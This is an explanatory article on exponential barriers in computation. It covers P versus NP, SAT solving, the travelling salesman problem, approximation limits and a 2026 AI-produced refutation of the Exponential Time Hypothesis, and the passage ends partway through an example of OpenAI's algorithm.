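# Exponential barriers in computing and machine learning, how they are overcome, and what they imply for rapid AI progress

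## What an exponential barrier is

A problem has an exponential barrier if the resources needed to solve it are proved or conjectured to grow at least exponentially with some measure of its size. The resource may be computing time, examples to learn from, or trials. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies such limits, took shape in the 1960s and 1970s. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* describes the field's basic question as whether the resources needed to solve a problem scale "reasonably" with its size n, as n or n² do, or "unreasonably", as 2ⁿ does.

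Some people argue that barriers of this kind rule out rapid progress in artificial intelligence. The strength of this argument depends on which resource grows exponentially, on which inputs it does so, and whether anyone has proved that it must.

### Growth rates

Suppose a program chooses yes or no for each of n variables by trying every combination. One variable allows two combinations, and each additional variable doubles the count, so n variables allow 2ⁿ. Another program multiplies two n × n grids of numbers by the schoolbook method, which takes about n³ steps. The table below shows how long each program would take at 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers.

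| n | n³ steps | Time for n³ | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² seconds |
| 50 | 125,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ seconds | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.001 seconds |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² seconds | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 300 | 27,000,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds | 2.0 × 10⁹⁰ | 6 × 10⁶⁴ years |

Up to n = 50 nobody would notice the difference. At n = 300 the search would take more than 10⁵⁰ times the age of the universe (about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years).

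Faster hardware barely increases the size of the exponential search a machine can finish. In one day the machine in the table can finish a 2ⁿ search with 76 variables. A machine twice as fast can manage 77, because 2ⁿ⁺¹ is twice 2ⁿ, and one a thousand times as fast can manage 86. By contrast, doubling the speed for the n³ program raises the largest table it can handle in a day from about 44 million rows to about 56 million.

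A better algorithm can help much more than a better machine, because it can reduce the base of the exponential. An example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether yes/no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Aaronson's survey *P ?= NP* (2017) cites a randomised method, published by Schöning in 1999, that needs about (4/3)ⁿ steps for n variables. With 100 variables, this method takes a few millionths of a second on the same machine, while trying every combination of values takes 40,000 years. The growth is still exponential, though, and with 300 variables the method takes about a trillion years.

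### Bounds, and the inputs they cover

The size of a problem usually means the length of its input, such as the number of variables, cities on a tour, or digits in a number. This choice affects which methods count as exponential. A thousand-digit number is easy to write down but too large for anyone to count to, because a number's value grows exponentially with its number of digits. A method that tries every possible divisor of a number is therefore exponential in the number of digits.

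To prove an upper bound, someone exhibits an algorithm and counts its steps. A lower bound is far harder to prove because it applies to every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet. Aaronson notes that many failed proofs argue that 3-SAT has 2ⁿ candidate answers and a program needs at least one step to reject each. The same argument would apply to 2-SAT, where each condition involves two variables, yet programs solve 2-SAT in time proportional to the length of the input. Similarly, Strassen found in the late 1960s that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n^2.81 steps, although the task seems to need n³.

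Most bounds concern the worst case, the amount of computation needed for the hardest input of a given size. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022) defines the worst-case running time T(n) as the largest number of steps a program takes on any input of length n. The program runs in polynomial time if there is a fixed k such that T(n) ≤ nᵏ + k for every n. The average case is the amount of computation typically needed for inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and it is undefined without one.

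An algorithm's worst-case running time can be far longer than its typical running time. Linear programming means maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints, and people have solved it with the simplex method since the 1940s. According to the lecture notes for the course *CS264*, the method's running time is exponential in the number of variables in the worst case but usually linear in practice. Roughgarden, in *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, calls this perhaps the most famous failure of worst-case analysis. But not every problem has such a gap. For the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers use, any polynomial-time method that worked on a tenth of the inputs would yield one that works on all of them.

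### P, NP and NP-hard problems

P is the class of yes/no problems that some program solves in polynomial time. Theorists use polynomial time as the cutoff partly because a polynomial-time program that calls another one still runs in polynomial time, and partly because P stays the same when the details of the computer change.

NP is the class of yes/no problems where every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. (NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial".) *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is trivial because it only means looking up 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster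 than trying every group of 300.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is called NP-complete. A reduction links two problems by quickly translating any instance of one into an instance of the other. To reduce an NP problem to 3-SAT, one writes the program that checks the evidence as a logic circuit, gives each gate its own variable, and adds conditions that make each variable match its gate's output. For example, "c is true exactly when a and b are both true" becomes three conditions: a or not-c; b or not-c; not-a or not-b or c. Some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all the conditions exactly when valid evidence exists. This is why, in Cook's example, a program that solved 3-SAT in n² steps could also factor 200-digit numbers within minutes.

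*The Status of the P versus NP Problem*, a survey by Fortnow, described the question of whether P equals NP as still open, and it remained open on 3 December 2026. Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP. In a 2012 poll that Aaronson cites, 126 respondents said P ≠ NP and 9 said P = NP. Aaronson is most persuaded by the fact that researchers have put thousands of problems in P and shown thousands of others to be NP-complete, but have never found a problem that belongs to both groups, which would prove P = NP.

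AI systems have recently resolved problems related to P versus NP, though not P versus NP itself. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP about computations built from addition and multiplication. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) said his confidence in P ≠ NP had fallen from 97% to 95% when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time, and had risen to 96% after the new proofs. Fortnow does not expect to see P versus NP settled in his lifetime "by man or machine", while Aaronson will not guess whether it takes a day or a year.

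A proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself establish an exponential barrier. It would rule out polynomial time, but the time required could still be something like n^(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial and slower than an exponential. The bounds in the VP ≠ VNP proofs lie in this range. A P ≠ NP proof would also leave the average case open. Cook points out that P could differ from NP even if every NP problem had a polynomial-time method that works on most inputs.

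### Very large inputs and real ones

Nearly all these statements are asymptotic, meaning they describe growth as n goes to infinity and don't determine what happens at any particular n. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial, yet no computer could run it even at n = 10. Windows on Theory's *Reasons to care* (2013), another blog post, gives the example of a method that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ · n steps, which grows only linearly but is unusable even at n = 1. The function 1.0000001ⁿ, by contrast, is exponential but is only about 1.1 at n = 1,000,000, and it does not overtake n¹⁰⁰⁰ until n reaches about 260 billion.

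The refutation of ETH is a recent and rather extreme case. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) calculates from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm does anything cleverer than exhaustive search only on inputs with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (a clause is one condition on the list). The observable universe has roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

Lower bounds can fail to describe real inputs in the same way. Perfect play in chess on an n × n board, with no limit on the length of the game, provably needs exponential time as n grows. Ordinary chess has only one board size, so perfect play takes some fixed amount of computation, and the theorem does not say how much.

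Asymptotic results are still useful, and Aaronson defends them on empirical grounds. He observes that, of the problems people care about, most of those in P can be solved in linear, quadratic or cubic time, while for most of the others every known method takes cⁿ steps, with c well above 1. This correlation has exceptions, so it is necessary to check each time whether a given bound matters in practice at a given problem size.

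### Time, examples and trials

In 3-SAT, computing time is the resource that grows exponentially. The list of conditions already determines the answer, so finding it requires computation but no further information.

The number of examples needed to learn a rule can grow exponentially. A rule that assigns yes or no to every combination of n yes/no inputs is a table with 2ⁿ rows. If the rows are unrelated, no amount of computation will let a learner work out the rows it hasn't seen, so it needs nearly the whole table. The sample complexity of a problem is the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy, however much computation is available. When the function to be learned is unrestricted, sample complexity grows exponentially with the number of input variables, which is called the curse of dimensionality.

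When a learner chooses what to ask or do and then sees the result, the resource is the number of queries or trials. For example, a lock with n switches might open at only one setting and give no other feedback. Each failed attempt eliminates one of the 2ⁿ settings, so finding the right one takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, and about half that on average. A faster computer doesn't help unless someone can build an accurate simulation of the lock, so that trials use computing time instead of attempts on the real lock.

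### How certain a barrier is

A few barriers have been proved without relying on unproven assumptions. The lock's barrier follows from simple counting, and the n × n chess result is also a theorem. Cook cites a more drastic example, Fischer and Rabin's proof that any program that decides all statements about the addition of whole numbers must, in the worst case, take at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on statements of length n, for some constant c > 0.

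Far more often the result is a conditional lower bound, a proof that a problem is hard if some unproved hypothesis is true. For example, the claim that no polynomial-time program solves a given NP-hard problem is conditional on P ≠ NP. The proof supports its conclusion only if the hypothesis is true, and some hypotheses turn out to be false, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) did. A failed hypothesis does not make the conclusion false, as Fortnow stresses in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The problem may still be hard, but the proof is no longer a reason to think so.

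The weakest grade is that nobody knows a fast method. Factoring large numbers on an ordinary computer is an example. The fastest known method takes on the order of 2^(n^(1/3)) steps for an n-digit number, no one has shown factoring to be NP-hard, and Aaronson gives reasons to think that it is not. Decades of failed attempts by motivated people are some evidence that no fast method exists. Still, testing whether a number is prime had the same status until 2002, when a polynomial-time method appeared. For graph isomorphism, which asks whether two networks have the same shape, the best bound stood from 1983 until Babai lowered it to just above polynomial, shortly before Aaronson wrote.

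### Workarounds

A workaround is an assumption or method that avoids a barrier by changing what is asked, what is given or what is guaranteed. The main kinds are these:

- Restrict the inputs. With two variables per condition instead of three, satisfiability takes linear time.
- Accept an approximate or sometimes wrong answer. Toss a coin for each variable in a 3-SAT problem, and on average at least seven eighths of the conditions hold, provided each involves exactly three variables.
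- Obtain more informative data. If the lock clicks whenever a switch reaches its correct position, about n attempts are enough.
- Exploit structure. A hundred whole numbers, none above 1,000, have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets but only about 100,000 possible totals, so a program that asks whether some subset adds up to a target can keep track of totals and ignore the subsets.
- Replace the problem. A chess program does not have to play perfectly on boards of every size; it has to beat its opponent on one.

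Some workarounds have barriers of their own. Setting the variables by coin toss satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average, because a condition on three variables fails under only one of their eight settings. Håstad proved in 1997 that if a polynomial-time method were guaranteed to beat seven eighths by any fixed margin, even only on lists where some assignment satisfies every condition, then P would equal NP. Cryptographers deliberately build problems for which they hope no workaround exists. Aaronson suspects that people overrate how well workarounds do in practice, because they never attempt the searches they think are hopeless. His example is a search for a 10-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia in a reasonable time. This is formally an ordinary NP search problem, but nobody would think of attacking it by brute force.

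## Hard search problems and how they are solved in practice

Engineers routinely solve instances of NP-hard problems so large that exhaustive search would take longer than the age of the universe. They check chip designs and software with SAT solvers, programs that decide whether yes/no variables can satisfy a long list of conditions. Logistics companies plan routes with programs for the travelling salesman problem. No worst-case guarantee explains how well these programs perform, and all of them fail on some inputs.

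### How a SAT solver works

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), a form of trial and error that records the reason for each failure. A clause, meaning one condition on the list, holds if at least one of its parts is true. The formula below is a shortened version of an example in the University of Washington's *CDCL*, a set of course notes. It has five variables and four clauses:

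- Clause 1: not-a or b or not-d
- Clause 2: not-a or not-b or c
- Clause 3: not-c or not-d
- Clause 4: d or e

A run of the solver could go like this:

1. Decide. Nothing is certain at the start, so the solver guesses that a is true. This forces nothing, so it guesses that e is true, which satisfies clause 4 and again forces nothing. Its third guess is that d is true.
2. Propagate. If all the parts of a clause but one are false, the last one must be true. With a and d true, clause 1 forces b to be true, and clause 3 forces c to be false.
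3. Hit a conflict. Clause 2 now fails, because a and b are true and c is false.
4. Learn a clause. The solver works backwards from clause 2. Clause 3 made c false, and combining the two clauses eliminates c, which leaves "not-a or not-b or not-d". Clause 1 made b true, and combining it with this result eliminates b. What remains is "not-a or not-d", and the solver adds it to the formula.
5. Jump back. The new clause concerns only the first and third guesses, so the solver returns to the first and drops the irrelevant guess about e as well. Since a is still true, the learned clause forces d to be false, and clause 4 then forces e to be true. One more guess, that b is true, forces c to be true, and every clause holds.

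The learned clause excludes all combinations in which a and d are both true, 8 of the 32. In a formula with a thousand variables, a clause of two parts would also exclude a quarter of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Solvers of the 1960s guessed and propagated too, but they did not record why a guess had failed, so they could run into the same conflict exponentially many times.

Buss and Nordström (2019), in *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving*, describe two other techniques that matter a great deal in practice. Solvers often restart, dropping all current guesses but keeping the learned clauses. They also delete most of the learned clauses after a while, because a long list slows propagation. If a conflict arises when no guesses are in force, the formula is unsatisfiable, and the solver can output a proof of this for a separate program to check.

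### What solvers can handle

According to Buss and Nordström, solvers routinely solve practical formulas with hundreds of thousands or even millions of variables, often in close to linear time. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best sequential solver solved 327 of 400 formulas within 5,000 seconds each, and the best parallel solver solved 337 within 1,000 seconds each. Some formulas were so large that solvers ran out of memory while reading them.

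More hardware added little in the 2026 competition. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a post by SAtRes, a research group that builds parallel solvers, reports that the best sequential program solved 276 formulas in up to 5,000 seconds each. The best program on 32 cores solved 300 in up to 1,000 seconds each, and one on 800 cores solved 301 in up to 200 seconds each. The 800-core program could therefore use 32 times as much computation per formula as the sequential one, but it solved only 25 more formulas. Dividing a search among many cores wastes some of the work, but such a small gain is also roughly what one would expect if the remaining formulas were exponentially hard.

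Nobody has a good theory of why CDCL does so well. Buss and Nordström say that the huge formulas it solves tend to come from problems that are large but in some sense easy, such as checking a circuit. They add that it is unclear why these problems stay easy after translation into clauses, since most solvers don't use information about where a formula came from. Researchers can also construct formulas with only a few hundred variables that no solver can handle.

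The methods with the best worst-case guarantees work quite differently. In *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024) explain one of them, Schöning's algorithm, which solves 3-SAT in about (4/3)ⁿ steps. It sets all the variables at random, then repeatedly picks a violated clause and flips one of its three variables at random. At least one of the three differs from its value in any given solution, so each flip has at least a one in three chance of moving closer to that solution. A run of 3n flips succeeds with a probability of at least about (3/4)ⁿ, so about (4/3)ⁿ runs are enough. Similar local search methods were the fastest in practice in the 1990s, but solvers that branch on guesses overtook them in the early 2000s. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) predicts that no version of the algorithm that refuted ETH in October 2026 will ever beat CDCL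 in practice.

### Pigeons and holes

Plain CDCL fails on a very simple kind of formula, which encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. Each pair of a pigeon and a hole has a variable, which is true if that pigeon is in that hole. Some clauses require every pigeon to have a hole, and others forbid any two pigeons from sharing one. The formula is obviously unsatisfiable, and with 20 holes it has only 420 variables.

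The difficulty comes from how CDCL learns. In step 4 above, the solver combined two clauses by a rule called resolution, which derives "P or Q" from "P or x" and "Q or not-x". A resolution refutation is a chain of such steps that starts from the formula's clauses and ends in a contradiction. Every clause basic CDCL learns comes from resolution, so whenever the solver reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, its run contains a refutation. If the shortest refutation is exponentially long, the run takes exponential time however well the solver guesses.

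Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the length of resolution refutations of the pigeonhole formulas is not bounded by any polynomial. Nordström and de Rezende (2023), in *Lecture 20*, state a stronger result, that for some constant δ > 0 and all large enough n, where n is the number of holes, every refutation has at least 2^(δn) steps. They also credit this bound to Haken, while Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, credit exponential bounds to later authors. The formula has about n³ symbols, so the bound is exponential in n but not in the formula's length. Other formulas have since been shown to need refutations whose length is exponential in the length of the formula.

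Proving such a theorem means ruling out every possible short refutation. Nordström and de Rezende give a later proof by Pudlák, which takes the form of a trial. A defendant maintains that the pigeons fit. A prosecutor asks whether particular pigeons are in particular holes, may discard old notes, and wins when the notes contain an open contradiction. The prosecutor follows an instruction book with a page for each set of notes that can arise. Reading a refutation of L steps backwards, from the contradiction to the original clauses, gives a winning book with at most about 2L pages, so it is enough to show that every winning book is long.

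The defendant starts by secretly assigning a quarter of the pigeons to random holes. For every other pigeon, the defendant answers "no" until the notes rule out half the holes, and then chooses a hole for it. To win against this strategy, the prosecutor must reach a page whose notes give the hole, or rule out half the holes, for each of at least n/4 pigeons. Each such page is consistent with only an exponentially small fraction of the possible secret assignments, so the prosecutor needs a book with exponentially many pages to win against all of them.

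People see at once, by counting, that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes, but resolution has no short way to express the counting argument. Haken noted that short proofs exist in extended resolution, which also allows new variables that abbreviate combinations of old ones, but a solver then has to find useful abbreviations.

A symmetry argument works too, and solvers can apply it automatically. The holes are interchangeable, so a solver can safely assume that pigeon 1 is in the last hole. *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) extends this idea to several pigeons at once. With five pigeons and four holes, the method puts pigeon 1 in hole 4, keeps pigeon 2 out of holes 1 and 2, and keeps pigeon 3 out of hole 1. Since hole 4 is taken, pigeon 2 has to go in hole 3, pigeon 3 in hole 2 and pigeon 4 in hole 1, which leaves no hole for pigeon 5. The solver reaches this contradiction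 by propagation alone, without guessing.

Anders and colleagues tested this and two similar rules on 5,344 formulas from past competitions. For 67 of them, about a second of preprocessing was enough, while the same solver without the rules ran out of time after 5,000 seconds. Few formulas gain this much. The leading programs in all three tracks of the 2026 competition included the team's symmetry tool. *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat* (2026) presents the team's newer version of the tool, which improved a leading solver's score on the 2025 competition formulas by 22%.

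A solver may fail to find a short refutation even when one exists. In *Hard Examples for Common Variable Decision Heuristics*, Vinyals (2019) constructed formulas that have refutations of polynomial length but take CDCL exponential time under several common rules for choosing the next guess. Buss and Nordström cite a more general result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method always finds a refutation close to the shortest.

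### Random formulas

Symmetry arguments don't help with random formulas, which have hardly any symmetry. Each clause of a random 3-SAT formula contains three of the n variables, chosen at random, and each is negated with probability 1/2. Any fixed assignment satisfies such a clause with probability 7/8. With m clauses, the expected number of satisfying assignments is therefore 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ, which drops below 1 when m exceeds about 5.19n. Nearly all large formulas become unsatisfiable earlier, at about 4.27 clauses per variable. Between 4.27 and 5.19, the expected number stays above 1 only because rare formulas have an enormous number of solutions.

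Random 3-SAT formulas are hardest when the ratio of clauses to variables is near 4.27. Well below this ratio, formulas have many solutions and a solver soon finds one, while well above it the clauses contradict each other in so many ways that refutations get shorter. Near the ratio, the time that conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) needs grows exponentially with the number of variables, and formulas with several hundred variables can be too hard to solve in practice.

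For unsatisfiable formulas, this difficulty is provably more than a weakness of current programs. Chvátal and Szemerédi showed in 1988 that random formulas with a fixed, sufficiently high number of clauses per variable almost always need exponentially long resolution refutations. Beame's *Proof Complexity and Its Applications* analyzes such bounds using a property called expansion. Any small group of clauses in a random formula involves many different variables, so no small group can produce a contradiction. The barrier holds in the average case, but only for methods based on resolution.

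### The travelling salesman problem

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through n cities. There are (n − 1)!/2 possible tours, about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20 cities. Bellman, and independently Held and Karp, published a much faster exact method in 1962. The best way to complete a trip depends on the current city and on which cities remain, but not on the order of the earlier visits. So for every set of cities, and every city in it that could come last, the method stores only the length of the shortest route from the start through that set. It computes each entry from the entries for sets with one city fewer:

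shortest(S, j) = the minimum, over all cities i in S other than j, of shortest(S without j, i) + distance(i, j)

There are about n2ⁿ entries, and each takes up to n comparisons, so the total is about n²2ⁿ steps. With 20 cities this is about 4 × 10⁸ steps. With 100 cities it is about 10³⁴, which would take about 400 million years on a machine that does 10¹⁸ operations a second.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that programs have found the shortest tour for traveling salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities. The Held–Karp algorithm, an exact method, takes on the order of n²2ⁿ steps for n cities, which at that size is a number with more than 25,000 digits. The essay also cites a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was known by 2007 to be within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

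A lower bound on tour length shows how far a known tour can be from the shortest one, even if the shortest is unknown. To compute it, the solver assigns every pair of cities a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the tour takes the road between them, and requires the numbers at each city to add up to 2. Minimising the total length under these constraints is a linear program. Every real tour satisfies the constraints, so no tour can be shorter than the program's answer. The answer usually contains fractions, such as half a road, so the solver adds constraints that all real tours satisfy but the fractional answer violates, which raises the bound step by step. When the constraints are not enough, the solver splits the problem into tours that use a certain road and tours that don't, and abandons either group once its lower bound exceeds the length of the best known tour.

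Good tours come from a separate search, which starts with any tour and repeatedly swaps a few roads for others that make it shorter. A tour exactly as long as the lower bound is optimal. For the world tour, there was still a small gap between the best tour found and the lower bound. Nothing guarantees in advance that the gap will close, and the branching can still take exponential time.

### Why random noise helps the simplex method

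Solvers often compute these lower bounds with the simplex method, which is fast in practice but takes exponential time in the worst case. The constraints of a linear program with n variables define an n-dimensional region with flat sides, and if there is a best point, at least one corner is best. The simplex method starts at a corner and keeps moving along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better. In 1972 Klee and Minty described a slightly squashed n-dimensional cube on which a standard rule for choosing the next edge takes the method through all 2ⁿ corners.

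Spielman and Teng showed in 2001 that such examples are fragile. They introduced smoothed analysis, which lies between worst-case and average-case analysis. An adversary chooses the input, and random noise then changes each of its numbers slightly. Smoothed analysis measures the expected running time over the noise for the adversary's worst choice. They proved that for a version of the simplex method, this time is polynomial in the number of variables, the number of constraints and 1/σ, where σ is the size of the noise.

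The version they studied follows the outline of the region's two-dimensional shadow. The turns at the outline's corners add up to 360 degrees, so if there are 2ⁿ corners, the average turn is only 360/2ⁿ degrees. Turns that small require the numbers in the program to be matched to one another with exponential precision. Random noise disrupts that match, and the expected number of corners that remain is polynomial.

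The first bound's exponents were too high to give realistic running times. Later researchers lowered them, and in 2025 Bach and Huiberts proved a bound that grows only as 1/√σ as the noise σ shrinks. They also showed that no simplex method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. The noise model is still somewhat unrealistic, because real linear programs contain many exact zeros, which the noise would change. The exponential barrier applied only to the simplex method. Khachiyan showed in 1979, using a different algorithm, that linear programming is in P.

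### Where approximation stops

Some polynomial-time methods for NP-hard problems guarantee an answer close to the best one. In a maximisation problem, a method's approximation ratio is the fraction of the optimum that it guarantees on every input. A standard example is Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the vertices of a network into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Choosing each vertex's group by coin toss cuts half of the edges on average, which gives a ratio of 0.5.

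In 1995 Goemans and Williamson raised the ratio to about 0.878. Their method assigns each vertex an arrow of length 1 in a high-dimensional space, with the aim of pointing the arrows of neighbouring vertices away from each other. Each edge scores (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between its two arrows, so it scores 0 if they coincide and 1 if they are opposite. Finding the arrows with the highest total score is a semidefinite program, which is related to a linear program and can be solved to any desired precision in polynomial time. The highest score is at least as large as the best cut, because a cut is the special case in which all the arrows lie along one line.

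The method then divides the space in two with a random plane through the centre and groups the vertices by the side their arrows fall on. The plane separates two arrows at an angle θ with probability θ/π. This probability divided by the edge's score is never below 0.878, a minimum reached at about 134 degrees. The expected cut is therefore at least 0.878 times the total score, and so at least 0.878 times the best cut.

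For three decades nobody knew whether a better method was possible. According to *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026), the best earlier result was that exceeding a ratio of 16/17, or about 0.941, is NP-hard. That left the ratios between 0.878 and 0.941 open, and a conjecture that Khot published in 2002 offered a way to settle them.

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns networks in which each vertex gets one of R labels and each edge has a rule under which the label at either end determines the label at the other. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) gives the formal definition. Max-Cut is a problem of this type with two labels, where the rule on every edge is that its two ends get different labels. If some labelling satisfies all the rules, it is easy to find one by trying each label at one vertex and following the rules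 from there, then doing the same in any separate part of the network. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard when even the best labelling breaks a few rules. For any small ε and δ, there should be a number of labels R for which it is NP-hard to tell networks where at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules can hold from networks where at most a fraction δ can.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, produced by an unreleased model, and a version for the proof checker Lean. The summary in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) says that the proof translates 3-SAT formulas into Unique Games in polynomial time, so that satisfiable formulas become networks of the first type and unsatisfiable ones become networks of the second. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years and had always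 believed it was true. She found the paper almost unreadable without AI's help and described its central construction as "a completely new bizarre code".

Khot and three colleagues had shown in the 2000s that the conjecture would make 0.878 the limit for Max-Cut. Guaranteeing any fixed ratio above the Goemans–Williamson value is now known to be NP-hard, and OpenAI's model also proved this directly, without using Unique Games. The conjecture also implies that, for many other optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than the standard semidefinite methods. In Vertex Cover, the task is to choose as few vertices as possible so that every edge touches at least one of them. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum number, and another of the new proofs shows that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

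These limits apply to guarantees that cover every network. On a particular network the arrow method can do much better than 0.878, since the ratio is that low only for edges whose arrows are about 134 degrees apart. The total score is also an upper bound on the best cut, so a user can check how far from optimal a cut could be, as with the world tour. The theorem also doesn't establish an exponential barrier, because in 2010 Arora, Barak and Steurer published an algorithm for Unique Games with a running time that grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

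## The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

NP-hardness alone does not establish an exponential barrier, so for about 25 years, theorists who wanted to establish one usually assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved ETH in October 2026.

### ETH and SETH

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. ETH is the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. The constant may be tiny, so an algorithm that takes 1.001ⁿ steps would be compatible with ETH. Refuting ETH means showing that 3-SAT can be solved in fewer than bⁿ steps for every base b > 1. Theorists call a running time subexponential if its exponent grows more slowly than n.

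The strong form, SETH, concerns k-SAT, where each clause involves at most k variables. It holds that for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps, so exhaustive search becomes nearly optimal as clauses get longer. Let s_k be the lowest value of s for which k-SAT can be solved in about 2^(s·n) steps. ETH is the claim that s_3 is above 0, and SETH is the claim that s_k approaches 1 as k grows. The 2026 algorithms show that s_k is 0 for every k.

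People believed ETH mainly because nobody had found a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. A 1985 method takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, Schöning's takes about 1.334ⁿ, and the fastest listed in Gaspers's *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2019) takes 1.307ⁿ. The base fell by less each time, and the growth stayed exponential. MIT course notes (2014) give this as the motivation for ETH: "we have not found such an algorithm for 3SAT".

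The evidence for SETH was similar. According to MIT's *SAT Algorithms* (2020), the best methods for k-SAT took 2^(n − n/(ck)) steps for some constant c, so the saving over exhaustive search shrank as k grew, as SETH predicts. For formulas with no limit on clause length, researchers had not found even a method that takes 1.9999ⁿ steps in more than 50 years of work.

### How the hypotheses made other problems look hard

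The hypotheses were popular because many other results followed from them. Suppose a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a network whose number of vertices is proportional to s, and the network has some property exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A subexponential method for checking that property would then give a subexponential method for 3-SAT, which ETH ruled out. Reductions to networks drawn without crossing lines square the size instead, so for these networks ETH gave only a barrier of 2^(c√n), where n is the number of vertices.

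SETH also produced barriers for problems that are already in P. An example is the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two lists of N strings of 0s and 1s, the task is to find a string from each list such that no position holds a 1 in both. Checking every pair takes about N² comparisons. The argument that nobody can do much better goes like this:

1. Take a k-SAT formula with n variables and split the variables into two halves. Each half has 2^(n/2) possible settings.
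2. For every setting of the first half, write a string with one position per clause. Put a 0 where the setting already makes the clause true, and a 1 where it doesn't. Do the same for the second half.
3. A string from one list and a string from the other have no 1 in common exactly when each clause is true under at least one of the two half-settings. Together, the two halves then satisfy the formula.
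4. Here N is 2^(n/2), so N² is 2ⁿ. A method for orthogonal vectors that took N^1.9 steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps for every k, and SETH would be false.

Other researchers used SETH to argue that computing the edit distance between two texts takes nearly quadratic time. The edit distance is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one text into the other.

### October 2026

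According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic published its paper a day later. Both companies formalised their proofs in Lean. Szeider checked the statement that OpenAI's Lean proof establishes and found that it expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that is still subexponential.

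For every fixed k, both algorithms solve k-SAT in 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps, up to a factor polynomial in the formula's size, where the O stands for an unstated constant. They also count the satisfying assignments, although deciding whether one exists in that time would be enough to refute ETH.

Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions of the proof within two days of OpenAI's announcement. By 28 November there was an even simpler proof, which the consultant John D. Cook calls elementary in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

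### How OpenAI's algorithm works

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the method in the main text of OpenAI's paper. The method starts from the fact that splitting a formula saves a lot of work. If 100 variables fell into two groups of 50 and no clause involved both groups, a program could count the solutions for each group and multiply the counts. That takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split this way because their clauses connect all the variables to one another.

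The algorithm avoids this problem by embedding the formula in a family of related sums, one for each value of a number T. At T = 0, the sum is the count to be computed. At certain other values, the formula does split and the sum is easier to compute. The sum is a polynomial in T, so enough information about it at those other values determines its value at 0.

Dias and Lima's example has three variables and two clauses, "a or b" and "b or c". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, give a clause "x or y" the score 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the two scores and adding up over all eight assignments gives 5. Now replace b in the second clause only with the blend (1 − T)b + Tc:

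- If c is 1, the second clause scores 1 whatever b is. Three settings of a and b satisfy the first clause, so these assignments contribute 3.
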